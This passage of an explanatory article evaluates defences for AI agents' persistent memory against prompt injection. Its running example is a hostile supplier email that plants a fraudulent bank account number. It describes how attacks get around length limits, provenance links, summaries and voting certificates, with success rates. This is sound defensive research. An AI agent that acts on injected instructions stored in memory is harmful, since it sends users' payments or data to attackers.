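| Rule | Attack success, similar text | Usefulness, similar text | Attack success, Mem0 | Usefulness, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | 10% | 76% |
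| Store nothing once a session has read outside text | 5% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 20% | 79% |
| Block sending in any session affected by outside text | 0% | 71% | 0% | 65% |
| No memory at all | 5% | 18% | 5% | 18% |

The attack still succeeded 5% of the time without memory, perhaps because the agent could read the email again.

Storing only the user's messages gives the best balance in this table. The supplier's email never gets into memory, though the joiner can bypass the rule by telling the agent, "Remember that the timber firm has a new account." The agent's own suggestions aren't stored either. Gemini's success rate at recalling earlier advice fell from 95% to 25% with similar-text retrieval, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 100% to 0%.

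The length limit works by splitting or shortening long instructions, so attackers write shorter ones. A supplier's name and account number, for example, fit easily into 80 characters. When memory was a simple list that the agent loaded in full, the limit made no difference, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

Blocking sending is the only rule in the table that has a proof. The system marks a session as tainted when the agent reads outside text, and it marks every memory written afterwards in that session. Loading a marked memory taints the new session, and a tainted session can't use any tool that sends data out. A planted instruction can have an effect only when it is in the context, and loading it there triggers the block.

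The guarantee holds only if the mark follows every copy of the text. *Trojan Hippo Bench* notes that the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that moves tainted content into an unmarked memory, or data hidden in requests to other tools. Nor does it prevent wrong answers. If the joiner asks for the supplier's account number, the agent can still give him the fraudster's, and he may type it into his bank's website himself.

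### Tracing a memory to its source with MemLineage

Blocking every outgoing action is a blunt way to use provenance. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) propose recording which earlier items influenced each memory and restricting only sensitive actions that rely on untrusted items.

1. The agent reads the email, and the system labels its text 3, for external. The joiner's own messages have the label 0, for trusted.
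2. The agent saves a note with the new account number. The system adds a digital signature, which reveals any later change to the note, and enters a fingerprint of the signed note in a permanent log.
3. The system records the email as a parent of the note and gives the link a weight from 0 to 1, an estimate of how much the email influenced the note.
4. The note inherits the least trusted label among the parents whose links exceed a threshold.
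5. In June, the system loads the note, checks its signature and attaches the label.
6. Before the payment goes through, a separate program checks where the account number came from. It can refuse the payment, ask the joiner, or replace the number with one from a trusted record.

Step 4 uses the rule

$$\ell(c) = \max_{p \in P_c}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\,\ell(p)$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the label of the new memory $c$, $P_c$ is the set of its parents, $w(p,c)$ is the weight of each link and $\tau$ is the threshold. The bracketed term is 1 if the link is strong enough and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the note has two parents, the email with a weight of 0.8 and a message from the joiner with a weight of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.3 both links count, and the note gets the email's label of 3.

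Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every link along the way exceeds the threshold. They assume that the attacker can't steal the signing keys or alter the surrounding software. The proof concerns labels, so it doesn't show whether an account number is correct, and it depends on the recorded links being accurate.

The researchers show how those links can fail. If the agent saves the note without recording the email as a parent, the system treats the note as trusted and allows the action. The same happens if the email's link has a weight of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.3. They also simulated a judging model whose estimates of the weight fell with each rewrite, from 0.9 to 0.63 and then to about 0.22 by the fifth, when the note lost its untrusted label.

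A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that rely on memories with no recorded parent. This closes the first gap but also blocks legitimate instructions that the user saved directly.

In a scripted simulation, MemLineage stopped all three types of attack and allowed all four harmless tasks. Signatures alone stopped only one type of attack. The other two got through because a trusted component had signed the hostile entry. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) also points out this weakness, that a signature shows who wrote an entry but not whether it's true. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate a success rate. In 20 trials with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the forbidden action 25% of the time without a defence and never with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

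Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tests close to the joiner's situation, using an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attacker succeeded in all six tests without a defence and in none with MemLineage. When the system could replace the attacker's payment details with trusted ones, it completed the original task in four of the six tests, compared with two without a defence.

The benchmark supplied the correct details for those replacements. A real product would need its own reliable record, such as invoice data from the bank. If the timber supplier really had changed banks, automatically correcting the payment from an old record would send the money to the wrong account, so asking the joiner would be safer.

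### How summaries erase provenance

Dash and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions for summarising a session often don't tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted text. In one MPBench attack, the attacker repeated a claim in the hostile text so that the summarising model would treat it as important. OpenClaw saved the claim in 45.1% of cases and Hermes in 85.2%.

A summary can also change who appears to have made a claim. Ouyang and Hou had an agent summarise a vendor's document and save the result under the user's identity. When the system relied only on signatures, it treated the summary as the user's own words in the next session and had no record of the document.

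Passing every warning label on to the summary avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose a background process like ChatGPT's dreaming combines 20 sessions, and each has a 20% chance of including outside text. The chance that none of them did is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

A cautious system would therefore mark about 99% of such summaries as untrusted. If it also blocked sending whenever an agent loaded one, the agent could do very little. Labelling each statement separately would let the agent do more, but the system would have to identify which session each statement came from, and MemLineage can get this wrong.

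### What SMSR's certificate guarantees

Sharma's own defence, SMSR, combines signatures with repeated voting. Each entry gets a signature, which is a code calculated with a secret key, and the system ignores any entry without a valid one. Someone who breaks into the database but doesn't have the key has practically no chance of adding an entry the system will accept. Signatures don't help with the joiner's email, because the agent saves the false number through the normal route and the system signs it.

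The voting is for attackers who can get signed entries into memory. The system finds the $m$ entries most relevant to a question, picks $k$ of them at random and has the model answer. It repeats this $n$ times. A judging model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict wins. If $t$ of the $m$ entries are hostile, the chance that a random selection contains none of them is

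$$p = \frac{\binom{m-t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

In the worst case, every selection with a hostile entry produces a malicious answer. The chance that these answers form a majority is then

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{i}(1-p)^i p^{\,n-i}$$

With 20 relevant entries and five rounds that each select five of them, one hostile entry gives $p = 0.75$ and $\delta \approx 10.4\%$. In 450 trials with these settings, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93 to 100% without the defence. The system still handled 85% of ordinary questions successfully, or 90% with signatures alone.

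The limit of 10.4% holds only if exactly one of the 20 entries is hostile, the selections are random and the judging model classifies the answers correctly. It rises to about 40% with two hostile entries and 68% with three. An attacker who can send one email can usually send three, so the certificate is much weaker for a personal agent than it first appears.

The voting can also discard correct information when few entries support it. If only one of the 20 entries in the joiner's memory held the supplier's real account number, that entry would appear in a majority of the selections 10.4% of the time. The same problem would affect a child's peanut allergy recorded only once. SMSR is better suited to the company knowledge bases that Sharma tested, where several entries may support the right answer. It also requires five answers and five judgements for each question.

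### Separate projects and selective loading

ChatGPT's project-only memory limits data theft, since an injection the agent reads while doing the joiner's accounts can't reach the medical details in another project. It doesn't protect his payment, because the email and the invoice both belong in the same project as his accounts.

In the earlier illustration, a successful injection could affect later sessions until someone removed it 50 sessions later. If the user divided those sessions evenly among five projects, only 10 would be exposed, and the expected number of affected sessions would fall from 4.8 to

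$$0.3(1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10) = 1.2$$

The real benefit is probably smaller, because planted entries mostly affect related requests and people tend to keep related work in the same project. The user also has to repeat facts that several projects need. An allergy saved for grocery orders wouldn't be available to an agent booking a restaurant in another project.

Selective loading keeps memories out of tasks that don't need them. Hermes puts its saved notes into every session, while OpenClaw loads them only when the agent decides to search. Dash and colleagues found that a stored attack affected a later, related request 64.7% of the time in Hermes and 17.4% in OpenClaw. With each type of attack weighted equally, about 43% of all attacks on Hermes and 5% of those on OpenClaw were stored and then affected a later request.

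Both agents used the same model, but they differ in other ways, so selective loading may not explain the whole gap. An agent that rarely searches its memory will also miss useful entries. Selective loading doesn't help the joiner, because the agent needs the timber supplier's account number when it is asked to pay the supplier.

### Review, expiry and rollback

The remaining controls deal with entries already in memory. If the joiner reviewed his agent's memories every week, a line giving the timber supplier's account number would look normal unless he could see that it came from an email and replaced an older number. A system can also quarantine a doubtful entry until someone checks it. *MemSentry* describes a design called MIVL that does this when an entry contradicts others or comes from a suspicious source.

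Expiry deletes entries after a set time, even if nobody has noticed a problem. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, planted instructions still worked after 100 harmless sessions, so waiting for them to fade isn't enough. If the joiner's agent deleted anything learned from email after two weeks, the false number would be gone before June. The record of a genuine change of bank would be deleted too, and the agent might go back to an account that no longer exists. Developers could reduce this problem by storing facts the user provides indefinitely and deleting facts from outsiders sooner.

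Rollback restores memory to an earlier state, but the user has to know roughly when the attack happened and loses everything the agent has learned since. Provenance allows a narrower repair. A developer could use MemLineage's parent links to find the notes that came from the false email and remove only those. The email must also be removed, or the agent may read it and save the number again. Neither method recovers a payment the agent has already made.

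### When a defence costs as much as having no memory

On average, the source rules in *Trojan Hippo Bench* left the agent far more useful than it was without memory. With similar-text retrieval, the agent scored 71% even under the strictest rules, compared with 18% without memory. But these averages include tasks that failed every time.

An agent that stored nothing after reading outside text could never recall what it had learned in a session involving email. If the joiner mainly wants his agent to remember what customers request by email, this rule is as bad for him as turning memory off. The rule that blocked sending could be worse, because it stopped the agent from replying to an email even when the user had supplied the whole reply, a task that needs no memory. However, it also blocked immediate data theft, which turning memory off wouldn't prevent.

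Ouyang and Hou simulated a defence that removed recall. It stopped all three attacks but left all four harmless tasks incomplete. They also tested a rule that refused any sensitive action when the context contained untrusted text. In 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text, the rule blocked the user's intended action every time. Checking the source of each detail of an action, such as the recipient or the amount, allowed nine of the 13 actions and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

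How much usefulness a person loses depends on which tasks he gives the agent. *Trojan Hippo Bench* notes that no public dataset shows how people divide their requests among the seven tasks, so its averages count them equally. Under a rule that scores 71%, someone who only asks an agent to remember his own preferences might lose almost nothing, while someone who runs a business by email might lose most of what he wanted memory for.
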